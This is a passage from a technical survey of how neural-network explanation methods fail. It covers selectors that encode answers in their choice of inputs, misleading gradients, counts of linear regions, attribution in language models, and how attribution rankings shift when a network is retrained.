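Three datasets each combine two of these formulas, and the sign of x₁₁ determines which one applies. In the dataset called AB here, A applies when x₁₁ is negative and B applies otherwise. AC and BC work the same way. A correct explanation for AB would list x₁, x₂ and x₁₁ when x₁₁ is negative, and x₃ to x₆ and x₁₁ otherwise.

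Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, measured how well networks learn these rules from 10,000 cases. They used the AUC, which here is the chance that a case with label 1 gets a higher score than a case with label 0, so guessing gives 0.5. A network that received only the relevant inputs for each case reached 0.82 on AB, 0.82 on AC and 0.90 on BC. A network that received all eleven inputs reached 0.56, 0.66 and 0.69. This second network had barely learned the AB rule, so even a perfect explanation of the network could differ from the rule.

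### How a selector can leave out the switch

L2X and INVASE, two methods from 2018, each train two networks together, much like the learned masks described earlier. A selector looks at the whole case and chooses which inputs to keep. A predictor then predicts the label from the inputs that remain, and the selector's choice serves as the explanation. L2X keeps a fixed number of inputs, while INVASE lets the number vary and penalises each input it keeps. INVASE's training in effect maximises the average of

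log q(y | kept inputs) − λ × (number of inputs kept),

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y, and λ is the penalty per input.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the best solution of this objective can be a very bad explanation. If the label is a fixed function of the inputs, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution keeps at most one input per case. The selector can compute the class and encode it in the choice of input, for example by keeping input 1 for class 1 and input 2 for class 2, so the predictor only has to learn this code. When labels are uncertain, different choices can stand for different probabilities.

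They also proved that the best solution leaves out the switch inputs when the rule is a tree in which those inputs determine which leaf applies and each leaf uses a different set of inputs. This is because, as with the learned masks, the predictor can already infer which leaf applies from which other inputs are selected.

Both problems occur in the selector function. Each of the following choices allows the predictor to be right every time:

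| Inputs kept | Average number |
| --- | --- |
| s and a when s = 1, s and b when s = 0 | 2 |
| a when s = 1, b when s = 0 | 1 |
| s when the output is 1, nothing when it is 0 | 1/2 |

The penalty favours the last choice, which makes it look as though neither a nor b ever matters.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) show in *Hide&Seek* that a selector can leave out the switch even if every leaf uses the same inputs, as long as the switch affects the output only through which of several ranges it falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on different drinks above and below 20 °C. The selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means warm. The selector can leave out a switch in this way at least as often as the switch's most likely range occurs, which is half the time for the sign of x₁₁. Training may not find this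 solution, or it may find one that leaves out the switch even more often.

### How often the methods select x₁₁

Since x₁₁ matters in every case, a correct method would always select it. Jethani and colleagues found these rates, in per cent:

| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB | 24.3 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 100 |
| AC | 31.2 | 47.2 | 24.5 | 100 |
| BC | 61.5 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 100 |

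In theory, the best solution never selects x₁₁. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's higher rates to incomplete training. L2X has no penalty, so it may include x₁₁ if its fixed number of inputs leaves room.

REAL-X, the paper's own method, trains the predictor separately from the selector's choices, on cases where each input is missing with probability 1/2. Because the inputs are removed at random, the pattern of missing inputs contains no information about the case, and the predictor has no code to learn. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X in most respects but trains the predictor jointly with the selector. The low rates for BASE-X suggest that joint training causes the omission.

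They also introduced EVAL-X, which trains a predictor in the same way, on inputs with random features missing, and uses it to evaluate any method's selections. On AB, INVASE's own predictor reached an AUC of 0.803, but EVAL-X reached 0.740 from the same selections. For REAL-X, the two figures were 0.782 and 0.774. INVASE's apparent advantage in accuracy therefore depended on information carried by which inputs it selected.

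The effect was much larger on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. When L2X kept one of the 784 pixels, its predictor still identified 96.0 per cent of the test digits. EVAL-X identified 11.4 per cent from the same pixels, which is about as accurate as guessing. In the same comparison, accuracy fell from 93.1 to 50.3 per cent for INVASE and from 93.8 to 86.7 per cent for REAL-X. EVAL-X has to learn to predict from every subset of pixels, so its errors could explain a small gap, but L2X's gap of 85 points is far too large for that. An evaluator trained on L2X's selections would not have revealed the problem, because it could learn the same code.

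### Choosing inputs one at a time

REAL-X always selected x₁₁, but its selections can still contain hidden information, because its selector sees the whole case and can pick inputs whose values happen to indicate the right answer. Given only a, the output of the selector function equals a with probability 3/4, and the same is true of b. If REAL-X kept a when s = 1 and b when s = 0, its predictor's best guess would be right in all eight cases, although s would never appear in an explanation. Adding s would raise the probability of the correct output from 3/4 to 1 and improve the objective by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. With a penalty above 0.29 per input, REAL-X would score higher on its objective by leaving out the switch.

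According to Oosterhuis and colleagues, such leakage is avoided if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected inputs. Keeping only a when s = 1 violates this condition, because changing s changes the selection even though s is not in it.

One experiment tested existing methods on ten random bits with the outcome (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉x₁₀)². Each bit acts as a switch for its partner, so x₂ is irrelevant when x₁ = 0. All 1,024 combinations were available, so the lowest error possible without leakage could be calculated for any average number of selected inputs. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had errors below this limit, so all four must leak. TabNet predicted the outcome perfectly from two inputs, which the formula makes impossible without leakage.

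Oosterhuis and colleagues avoid leakage by choosing inputs in steps. Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), starts with every input hidden, so its first choice can't depend on the case. Each later choice, including when to stop, depends only on the inputs already selected, none of which can be removed. For the selector function, starting with the switch s takes two inputs in every case, while starting with b takes 2.5 on average. A penalty on the number of inputs therefore favours starting with s, and SUWR then follows the same path as the CPT-tree with s at the root.

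SUWR selected x₁₁ in every case on all three datasets and consistently selected it first on BC. It also found at least 97 per cent of the relevant inputs, although a fifth of its selections on AB were irrelevant. Its AUC was 0.81 on AB, 0.82 on AC and 0.90 on BC, close to the AUC of the network given only the relevant inputs.

If SUWR's choices involve no randomness, changing the unselected inputs can't affect its selection or its prediction, so the selected inputs are a sufficient set for the selector and predictor together. An auditor can test any other selector and predictor for this property by changing the unselected inputs and running both networks again. L2X's single pixel would fail this test, since replacing the other 783 pixels with those of a different digit would usually change the answer. But SUWR explains only its own predictions, so to apply it to an existing network, an auditor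 would have to train it to imitate that network, as with the learned masks.

### Later tests, and the effect of more data

Ellinson and colleagues' method, Hide&Seek, replaces most of an unselected input's value with a random draw from that input's values in the data, so the predictor never receives a missing input. Leakage would be impossible if the selector made all-or-nothing choices and the draws took the selected inputs into account. Hide&Seek meets neither condition, so a predictor could in principle learn to recognise implausible combinations of values.

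Over 20 runs on each x₁₁ dataset, the median rate of selecting x₁₁ was about 51 per cent for INVASE, 58 per cent for L2X, and 100 per cent for both REAL-X and Hide&Seek. INVASE's median is close to the 50 per cent achievable according to the theory, but individual runs with correlated inputs ranged from 6 to 84 per cent. The switching input, x₁₁, accounted for almost all the relevant inputs that INVASE missed. When Ellinson and colleagues added x₁₁ to INVASE's selections by hand, the selections contained at least 99.8 per cent of the relevant inputs.

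The task was harder with real inputs. Ellinson and colleagues took records of 30,000 credit card customers, used age as the switching input, and generated labels from the same formulas. Hide&Seek found 87 to 96 per cent of the relevant inputs on the three switch problems, but 28 to 39 per cent of the inputs it selected were irrelevant.

They also applied SHAP to boosted trees, and these results help to separate errors in the explanation from errors in the model. For formula A alone, with no switch, SHAP's top-ranked inputs included 64 per cent of the relevant ones when the trees had 10,000 training cases, and 98 per cent when they had a million. SHAP itself hadn't changed, so most of the original shortfall must have come from what the trees had learned. On the switch datasets, the extra data made little difference:

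| Training cases | AB | AC | BC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 72% | 74% | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 73% | 76% |

This suggests that SHAP was the main problem on these datasets. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the million-case figures come from a single run and the comparison doesn't show that the trees had learned the switch.

### Networks with known weights

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set a network's weights by hand so that it computes the rule exactly, which removes the uncertainty about whether it learned the rule. They also train an ordinary network on the same data for comparison. In one test, a switch input c, which is 0 or 1, determines the weight on a continuous input x. The table gives each method's mean squared error against the scores that Lee and colleagues define as correct. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values.

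| Method | Handmade network | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 |

Integrated gradients had no error on the handmade network, so its error on the trained one probably comes from imperfect learning. The other two methods had almost the same error on both networks, so imperfect learning can't be the main cause of their error.

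But the definition of a correct score may be at fault. Lee and colleagues define the correct score for c, the switch input, as the change in output when c is reset to 0 while x is held at 0. When x is 0, its weight makes no difference to the output, so the correct score for c is always 0, and a method that gives c any credit gets a worse result.

A similar problem affects their test in which c = 1 cancels the effect of x. The scores they treat as correct give x the credit it would have had without the cancellation, and give c an equal and opposite score. On the handmade network, gradient-based methods gave both inputs a score of zero. The zero for x counts as an error, although x has no effect in the context c = 1.

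In their synthetic tests, Raskutti and colleagues make predictions with the true function instead of a network. This rules out errors in learning, but they still have to choose which scores are correct.

Lee and colleagues built a switch into a language model too. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to give one fixed reply whenever a rare English word appears in the prompt. The rest of the prompt then has no effect on the reply. Both versions they made responded correctly to the word in every test, so the researchers knew that the models had learned the switch. They then scored attribution methods on how much credit each gave the rare word, where higher is better. Removing parts of the prompt one at a time scored 1.00 for the version with more aggressive training and 0.08 for the milder one. Integrated gradients scored close to zero for both.

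### Gradients that highlight an empty block

In some problems, the location of the informative inputs varies from example to example. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, designed a dataset called BlockMNIST to study this. Each image has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains a square pattern that carries no information about the class. The digit is placed at random in the top or bottom block, so the switch is the digit's position, which no single pixel determines.

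Standard networks classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel in the null block to zero, the predicted class stayed the same for almost every image. Yet the networks' gradients were large in both blocks. The researchers call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also highlights places where the informative pixels appear in other images.

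Results on a second dataset, in which the digit is always on top, support this explanation. Standard networks trained on it had large gradients only in the digit's block. The results were similar for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits together. Five other attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, also highlighted the null block when the digit could be in either place.

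Other networks were trained to resist adversarial attacks, using images with small changes chosen to mislead the network. They were just as accurate on BlockMNIST as networks trained normally, but their gradients highlighted only the digit.

The large gradients in the null block don't contradict the result of the test with zeroed pixels. That test measured whether the predicted class changed, while the gradient measures changes in the underlying score, which can be large without changing the class. Zeroing the block also only replaces the pattern with a blank, while the gradient covers small changes of every kind, including the first strokes of a digit. A network that detects digits in both places should respond to those strokes. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but point out that a user could easily mistake the highlighted pattern for the reason behind the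 prediction. The network's class therefore hardly depends on the null block in a region where that block contains only the pattern or a blank, but may depend on it where the block can also contain a digit.

Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version with d blocks. The signal appears in one of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, and the remaining blocks contain only weak noise. If an extremely wide network with one hidden layer separates the two classes by the largest possible margin, its gradient in every case has the same size in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the others. The gradient therefore shows which blocks can contain the signal, but not which one contains it in a given case.

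The smallest version they tested has ten inputs and no noise. One of the first five inputs is 1 or −1, the other nine are 0, and the label is the sign of the nonzero input. If Σ is the sum of the first five inputs, the solution in their proof is proportional to

max(0, 1 + Σ) − max(0, 1 − Σ).

This function contains no switch because it only adds five numbers. Changing any of the first five inputs from 0 to 1 or −1 would change the output, so equal gradients accurately describe the network. The process that generated the data picks out one input per case, but the network learned a simpler rule that gives the same answers.

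Adversarial training rules out this simple solution. Shah and colleagues allowed an attacker to shift every input by up to 0.35, which is enough to turn a sum of 1 into −0.75 and reverse the answer. A network can resist the attack by setting any value between −0.35 and 0.35 to zero before adding. The gradient is then zero for the four empty inputs and nonzero for the informative one, which matches what they found in robust networks. In this example, standard and robust networks have different gradients because they compute different functions, and the gradient is accurate for both.

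On ordinary photographs, Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels in each image by gradient and trained new networks on only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones. For standard networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy when the researchers kept fewer than about 40 per cent of the pixels. For robust networks, the highest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy. This evidence is weaker than the BlockMNIST results because it depends on the new networks learning the same features as the original. The new networks might also learn to predict the class from the choice of pixels itself, the problem that Jethani and colleagues identified in evaluations based on retraining.

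### Checking the network before grading the explanation

Some benchmarks assume that the network has learned the intended rule. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that don't predict the class, and assumes that the network relies on the shape. In a similar test by Lee and colleagues, attribution methods placed over 90 per cent of the credit on the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70 per cent for a vision transformer. The transformer may use the background, or the methods may credit the background wrongly. An auditor could find out by changing the background behind each shape and checking whether the output changes.

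The same approach works for a network trained on the AB dataset. An auditor would apply the query test to cases where x₁₁ is negative, redrawing x₃ to x₆, and then to the remaining cases, redrawing x₁ and x₂. Reversing the sign of x₁₁ would show whether the network uses the switch. Because the inputs are independent, none of these changes produces an implausible case. The network may change gradually from one formula to the other near x₁₁ = 0, so the auditor should test a narrow band around zero separately.

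If changing x₃ alone changes the output when x₁₁ is clearly negative, the network hasn't fully learned the switch. An explanation that lists x₃ there may be right about the network, even though the benchmark counts it as a mistake. If changing x₃ doesn't affect the output anywhere in that region, an explanation that lists x₃ is wrong.

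## Functions and inputs that do not split into a few simple contexts

The x₁₁ datasets contain a deliberate switch. A network trained on real data may have learned a function that has no switch, or whose switch is so gradual or complicated that no short list of regions describes the function.

### Linear functions, parity and majority votes

A linear function with non-zero weights depends on every input everywhere. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, then raising x₂ by 0.5 raises the output by 0.05 whatever x₁ is. The weights, one number per input, describe this dependence completely, so a list of regions would add nothing.

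An auditor who looked for regions anyway could appear to find some, because any tolerance is easier to meet in a narrow region. With a tolerance of 0.05, x₂ fails over its full range but passes in each half. To avoid this, the auditor can first fit a linear model to the network's outputs and check its errors on new cases. If all the errors are within the tolerance, reporting the linear model's weights is better than reporting regions. The check takes a few hundred runs of the network, though it can miss a small region where the network isn't linear.

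The parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its n bits are 1, is the exclusive-or from earlier. In every context, its output depends on every bit that the context leaves unfixed, so a decision tree for ten bits needs all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves.

A chain event graph is much smaller, because it only has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Ten bits need 19 internal nodes (one for the first bit and two for each of the others) instead of the tree's 1,023. But the graph doesn't show any input to be irrelevant, because none is. The best fix is to replace the ten bits with one new input, the parity of their sum, but someone has to think of that input first, and searching for irrelevant inputs doesn't help find it.

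Regions of arbitrary shape don't help with parity either. The cases with an even number of ones form a region where the output is always 0, so by the definition of context-set specific independence (CSSI), no input matters there. This is true but useless, because the region only restates the output, and a region like this can be defined for any classifier. An auditor can rule out such regions by defining the region without the input under test. For parity, the output then still depends on bit i, because the other bits alone don't determine whether the total is odd or even.

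In a majority vote, an input can become irrelevant, but no single other input can make it so. With eleven voters, a given vote can't change the result once six of the other ten agree. The smallest contexts that make this vote irrelevant therefore fix six others at the same value. There are 420 such contexts, and each covers only one case in 64. Yet if all combinations are equally likely, the vote is irrelevant in 75 per cent of cases, because the other ten are split five to five only in the remaining 25 per cent.

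That last condition replaces all 420 contexts with one exact statement, and it doesn't use the vote under test. But the region is different for each of the eleven voters, and its boundary depends on a sum of ten inputs, so a tree that splits on one input at a time would have trouble finding the region.

### A gate that closes gradually

The selector function switches abruptly between a and b. A smooth version is

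f = g(s)·a + (1 − g(s))·b, where g(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−5s)),

with s uniform between −1 and 1, and a and b between 0 and 1. The weight on b is 1 − g(s). It is 0.38 at s = 0.1 and 0.007 at s = 1, and it never reaches zero, so b is never exactly irrelevant. Moving b from 0 to 1 changes the output by exactly this weight, so the auditor can apply the tolerance to the weight directly.

The table shows how much of the range of s allows b to be treated as irrelevant. The last column uses 50 instead of 5 in the formula, which makes the gate ten times steeper.

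| Tolerance | Gate with 5 | Gate with 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 28% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 45% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 43% |

With the gradual gate, two auditors using different tolerances could correctly report different results for the same network, one finding that b has no effect in a fifth of cases and the other in 4 per cent. At a tolerance of 0.05, b has no effect on a fifth of the range and a has none on another 21 per cent, which leaves 59 per cent where both inputs matter.

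An auditor who reports the whole curve does not have to defend a single tolerance. This takes no extra runs, because the auditor can record the size of each change and apply every tolerance afterwards. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, 1,000 random cases give the entire curve to within 4.3 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The curve also shows whether the network has a distinct switch. The steep gate's curve hardly changes between tolerances of 0.1 and 0.001, so its region is a property of the network, whereas the gradual gate's region depends largely on the tolerance the auditor chooses.

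The drawback is that the result is harder to state briefly. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer still has to choose a tolerance. The network doesn't determine one, so the choice should be based on how large a change would matter when the network is used.

### Millions of linear pieces

ReLU networks can switch abruptly because each unit is either on or off. Inputs with the same pattern of on and off units share one linear formula and form a linear region. However, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of a linear region in use that don't agree. One small network in the paper has from three to seven regions, depending on the definition.

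These regions rarely look like contexts. A unit in the first layer switches where a weighted sum of the inputs crosses zero, and training usually gives every input some weight in that sum. The boundary is then oblique (tilted relative to every axis), so no threshold on one input can match it. Boundaries from later layers also bend wherever they cross an earlier one. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) points out that such a boundary can cross itself or consist of separate pieces.

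They also counted the regions of small trained networks exactly. The task was easy, since the data came from three round clusters of points. These are the average counts for networks with five inputs and 16 units in each hidden layer:

| Hidden layers | Linear regions |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 5.03 million |

Gaines and Bi stopped the search at eight million regions for a network with eight inputs and 128 units, trained on Californian house prices. According to *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025), Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014 that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

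Stargalla and colleagues prove that even counting a network's regions exactly is #P-hard with one hidden layer, so almost certainly no fast method always works. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard just to decide whether a network has more than one region. An auditor with the weights therefore has no fast, fully reliable way to tell whether the network is a linear function.

The problem is smaller than the raw count implies, however. Separating three clusters does not require five million formulas, and neighbouring regions can have almost the same formula. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this similarity between neighbouring regions in trained networks.

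What matters more for an audit is that an input's coefficient is seldom exactly zero. In a network with one hidden layer, the coefficient is a sum over the units that are on, with each unit contributing its weight on the input times its weight in the output. The sum is zero only if every active unit ignores the input or the terms happen to cancel. The hand-built selector network manages this because the unit that passes on a gives b a weight of 0. Suppose training had left a weight of 0.01 there instead:

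max(0, a + s − 1 + 0.01b) + max(0, b − s).

When s = 1, changing b now moves the output by 0.01. The network is almost as accurate as before, but its output is no longer exactly independent of b in this context. So even when a network's units switch off completely, a test for independence usually needs a tolerance.

### Merging regions, or writing them all out

One remedy is to merge regions that differ little. Plate and colleagues do this after training, to speed up optimisation problems that contain a network. Their method removes units that are almost always off, then merges units whose outputs are nearly proportional and makes units that are almost always on permanently on. It also adjusts the constants in the next layer to correct for the average error these changes introduce. In one example, the method reduced a network from 107 regions to 44, and the new outputs matched the old ones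 with an R² of 0.998.

That network had random weights, so the example doesn't show how far a trained one would shrink. The reduced network also computes a different function from the original. An R² of 0.998 leaves a typical error of about 4.5 per cent of the output's standard deviation, and the error could be much larger on rare inputs. An auditor could use the reduced network to suggest regions but would have to test them on the original.

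The opposite approach is to list every region. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) converts a ReLU network into a tree that gives the same outputs up to rounding. The tree has one level for each hidden unit, with splits that test whether that unit is on. Each leaf holds the linear formula for one pattern of on and off units. A full tree for 12 hidden units has 4,096 leaves, and one for 96 units, the size of the largest network in the paper's feature-importance experiments, would have about 8 × 10²⁸.

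Their algorithm, RENTT, avoids this by building only the branches that training cases reach. Its running time grows only a little faster than the number of units. Its memory use grows faster, and they estimate that 10,000 hidden units would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes. If an auditor changes one input of a real case, the altered case may have a pattern that no training case had, and the pruned tree will have no branch for it until someone adds one.

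The leaves give an auditor the exact coefficient of every input in every region that training cases reach. For a network that had learned the absolute value of x, the tree gave x a coefficient of −1 below zero and 1 above zero. But if a leaf gave postcode a coefficient of zero, that would hold only within the leaf, and the leaf's boundaries probably depend on postcode too.

The trees are also hard to read because each split combines many inputs. Monke and colleagues accept this and summarise the leaves as importance scores for a single case, a region or the whole model. Their global score gives every region equal weight, so a region with one training case counts as much as one with thousands. An auditor who wants to describe typical cases should weight the regions by how many cases they contain.

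The auditor doesn't need the tree for a single case, because the coefficients in the case's leaf are the gradient of the network's output before any final nonlinear step. The way to find readable regions with the least computation is probably to compute the gradient for a large sample, mark the cases where the coefficient of postcode is below the tolerance, and train a small decision tree on the other inputs to predict the marks. This learned boundary is approximate, and gradients don't show jumps into other regions, so the auditor still has to run the query test inside it.

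### Pixels and tokens

A statement about a context is less useful when the inputs it mentions don't mean the same thing in every example. "Has a credit history" means the same thing for every applicant to a lending model, but the corresponding statement for an image would be something like "pixel 300 is black". If the digit in the image moves one place to the right, what was true of pixel 300 is now true of a different pixel, although the digit is the same. BlockMNIST had the same problem, since no single pixel was the switch.

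Pixels also share influence over the output. If a network's output were the average brightness of a 28 × 28 image, changing one pixel could move it by at most 1/784, or about 0.0013. At a tolerance of 0.01, every pixel would count as irrelevant, even though together they completely determine the output.

The natural fix is to change many pixels together, for instance by replacing the whole background behind an object. Facts recorded with the image, such as which hospital scanner produced it, can also define the regions. Both methods take extra work because someone has to outline the objects or collect the labels, and a mistake in an outline can look like an effect of the background. The replacement also has to look natural, since the network may never have seen a blank patch. Finding that a group of pixels matters doesn't show which part of the group is responsible.

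Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The seventh token may be "not" in one prompt and "the" in the next, and adding a word at the beginning shifts every later token. Llama 3.1, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so fixing the tokens at two positions gives more than 16 billion possible contexts. A useful context cannot depend on position. One example is the presence of a rare word anywhere in the text, which Lee and colleagues trained a small model to react to.

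Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, work with larger units, such as an instruction, a retrieved document or one turn of a conversation. Their method, RISE, scores unit Cᵢ by

Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all other units),

where T is the model's next token or its probabilities. I is conditional mutual information, the amount that Cᵢ reveals about T once the other units are known. Each score is then divided by the total. A unit scores zero exactly when the output is conditionally independent of it given the rest of the prompt, so the score connects directly to independence.

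Sengupta and colleagues prove that if two units are exact copies, both score zero, since each adds nothing to the other. They present this as an advantage, because repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important. But an auditor who read the scores as a list of what the model uses would conclude that it ignores a repeated instruction, even if it follows that instruction exactly. The formula also conflicts with their introductory example, in which two people give the same directions to a café. The paper suggests that the first person should get the credit and the second almost none, but the formula gives both zero.

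Merging copies into one unit before scoring fixes this. Paraphrases are harder to find than exact copies, though, and passages that only partly overlap can't be merged cleanly. Testing every possible group is feasible only for short prompts, since ten passages already form 1,023 groups.

Mutual information also requires a distribution. Each passage in a single prompt has fixed content, so the auditor has to specify what else could have appeared in its place. Sengupta and colleagues report that their scores were more stable than perturbation-based ones in experiments with redundant prompts and retrieved documents. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a score is accurate, because a score that is always zero for a repeated instruction is also stable.

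### Contexts defined on features inside the network

Contexts can also be defined by what the network computes from the text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. A context such as "the refund feature is active" could then cover thousands of differently worded prompts, which no list of tokens could do.

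In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined how far such features can be trusted. By their criteria, a feature should reliably activate when its concept appears in the input, and changing the feature should change the concept's role in the output. Using publicly available autoencoders for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they reproduced the basic results that Anthropic researchers had reported for a larger model. But the effect of changing a feature depended heavily on the layer, the size of the change and the surrounding text. Features on similar themes were also hard to tell apart.

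Both weaknesses would affect a region-by-region audit. If a coffee feature also activates on coffins, the region "prompts about coffee" will include prompts about funerals, and a dependence found in that region may come entirely from the funeral prompts. A feature can also activate weakly or strongly, so the auditor has to choose a cut-off for the region as well as a tolerance for the output.

Setting a feature by hand can also create implausible cases inside the network. In an example that Ronge and colleagues take from Anthropic, researchers fixed a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its highest normal value. Before the change, the model suggested walking when asked for the best way to a nearby grocery store. Afterward, it suggested walking across the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the answer, but not that it does so at the levels ordinary prompts produce.

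The available features are also incomplete. The largest autoencoder in that work has about 34 million features, and the work suggests that a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger. Even 34 million features form about 6 × 10¹⁴ pairs, far too many to search for joint switches.

Ronge and colleagues tested individual features but did not test independence within a context that a feature defines, so whether independence would hold in such contexts is an open question. For now, features are better at suggesting regions than at defining them. An auditor could collect prompts where a feature is active, have people remove the ones that don't belong, and then test the model by changing the text. The human sorting takes time, but the final claim then no longer depends on the feature's label.

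### Networks that change when retrained

Even with good units and clear boundaries, the description of a region may hold for only one training run. Suppose the data contains an input a′ that always equals a. One network might compute the selector function from s, a and b, and another from s, a′ and b. Both are equally accurate on all the data, but only the first ignores a′ when s = 1.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of correlated inputs, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts a first input above a second whenever the model relies more on the first. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce, and complete if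 it orders every pair of inputs.

A complete ranking has to put either a or a′ first, say a. If the ranking is also stable, it puts a first for every model, including the one that relies more on a′, so it isn't faithful to that model. The proof assumes that training can produce both models, and the paper's experiments suggest that it often can.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on measurements of breast tumours and ranked the 30 inputs by their average absolute SHAP value. For 87 per cent of the 435 pairs of inputs, the order flipped in more than 10 per cent of runs. When they explained a single network 20 times, only 11 per cent of the pairs were that unstable, so sampling error in SHAP explains little of the instability. But each run also used a different split of the data. In a similar test with boosted trees, holding the data fixed cut the number of unstable pairs from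 162 to 102, so 87 per cent probably overstates the effect of retraining alone.

In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with several correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 boosted-tree models. For 43 per cent of the applicants who were refused, the main reason given for the refusal depended on which model was used.

Correlation alone doesn't make the order of two inputs' importance unstable. The inputs must also be about equally important. In real data on 32,581 loans, an applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much, so their order never became unstable. A survey of 77 public datasets found at least one unstable pair in 68 per cent of them. That survey also used boosted trees, so it gives only a rough idea of how often neural networks would have the problem.

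To deal with this instability, Caraker and colleagues average the scores over many separately trained models and report near-ties as ties, which gives up completeness. They recommend at least 25 models, which was enough on their simulated data. On the tumour data, the order of the two most unstable inputs flipped 45 per cent of the time with single models and 30 per cent of the time with averages of 25. It stopped flipping with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models. Unless they drew some models more than once, only one average of 50 was possible, so the order could not have flipped.

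Averaging over networks works better for ranking inputs than for showing which inputs matter in a particular region. If half the networks use a when s = 1 and the other half use a′, each network ignores one of the two inputs, but the average depends on both. Averaging also blurs the boundaries between regions. If each network switches abruptly from b to a, but the switch points are spread evenly between s = −0.2 and s = 0.2, the average weight on b falls steadily from 1 to 0 across that interval.

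A better method is for an auditor to run the same region test on each retrained network and report how many pass. If all 25 pass, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 11 per cent of networks from the same training procedure would fail. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 networks with no failures, which is feasible for a small lending model but not for a large language model.

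Testing correlated inputs as a group takes less work. In Caraker and colleagues' simulations with correlations of 0.9, inputs within a correlated group changed order in 48 per cent of comparisons between runs, while inputs from different groups did so in less than 2 per cent. In the example with the copy, both networks ignore a and a′ together when s = 0. But an auditor who tests the two inputs as a group can't tell which one a network uses, and this matters if one is income and the other is a stand-in for ethnicity.

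An audit of one deployed network doesn't need findings that are stable across training runs. If that network ignores a′ when s = 1, the finding is true even if another run would have produced a network that uses a′ there. But the auditor has to repeat the tests every time the developer retrains the network.
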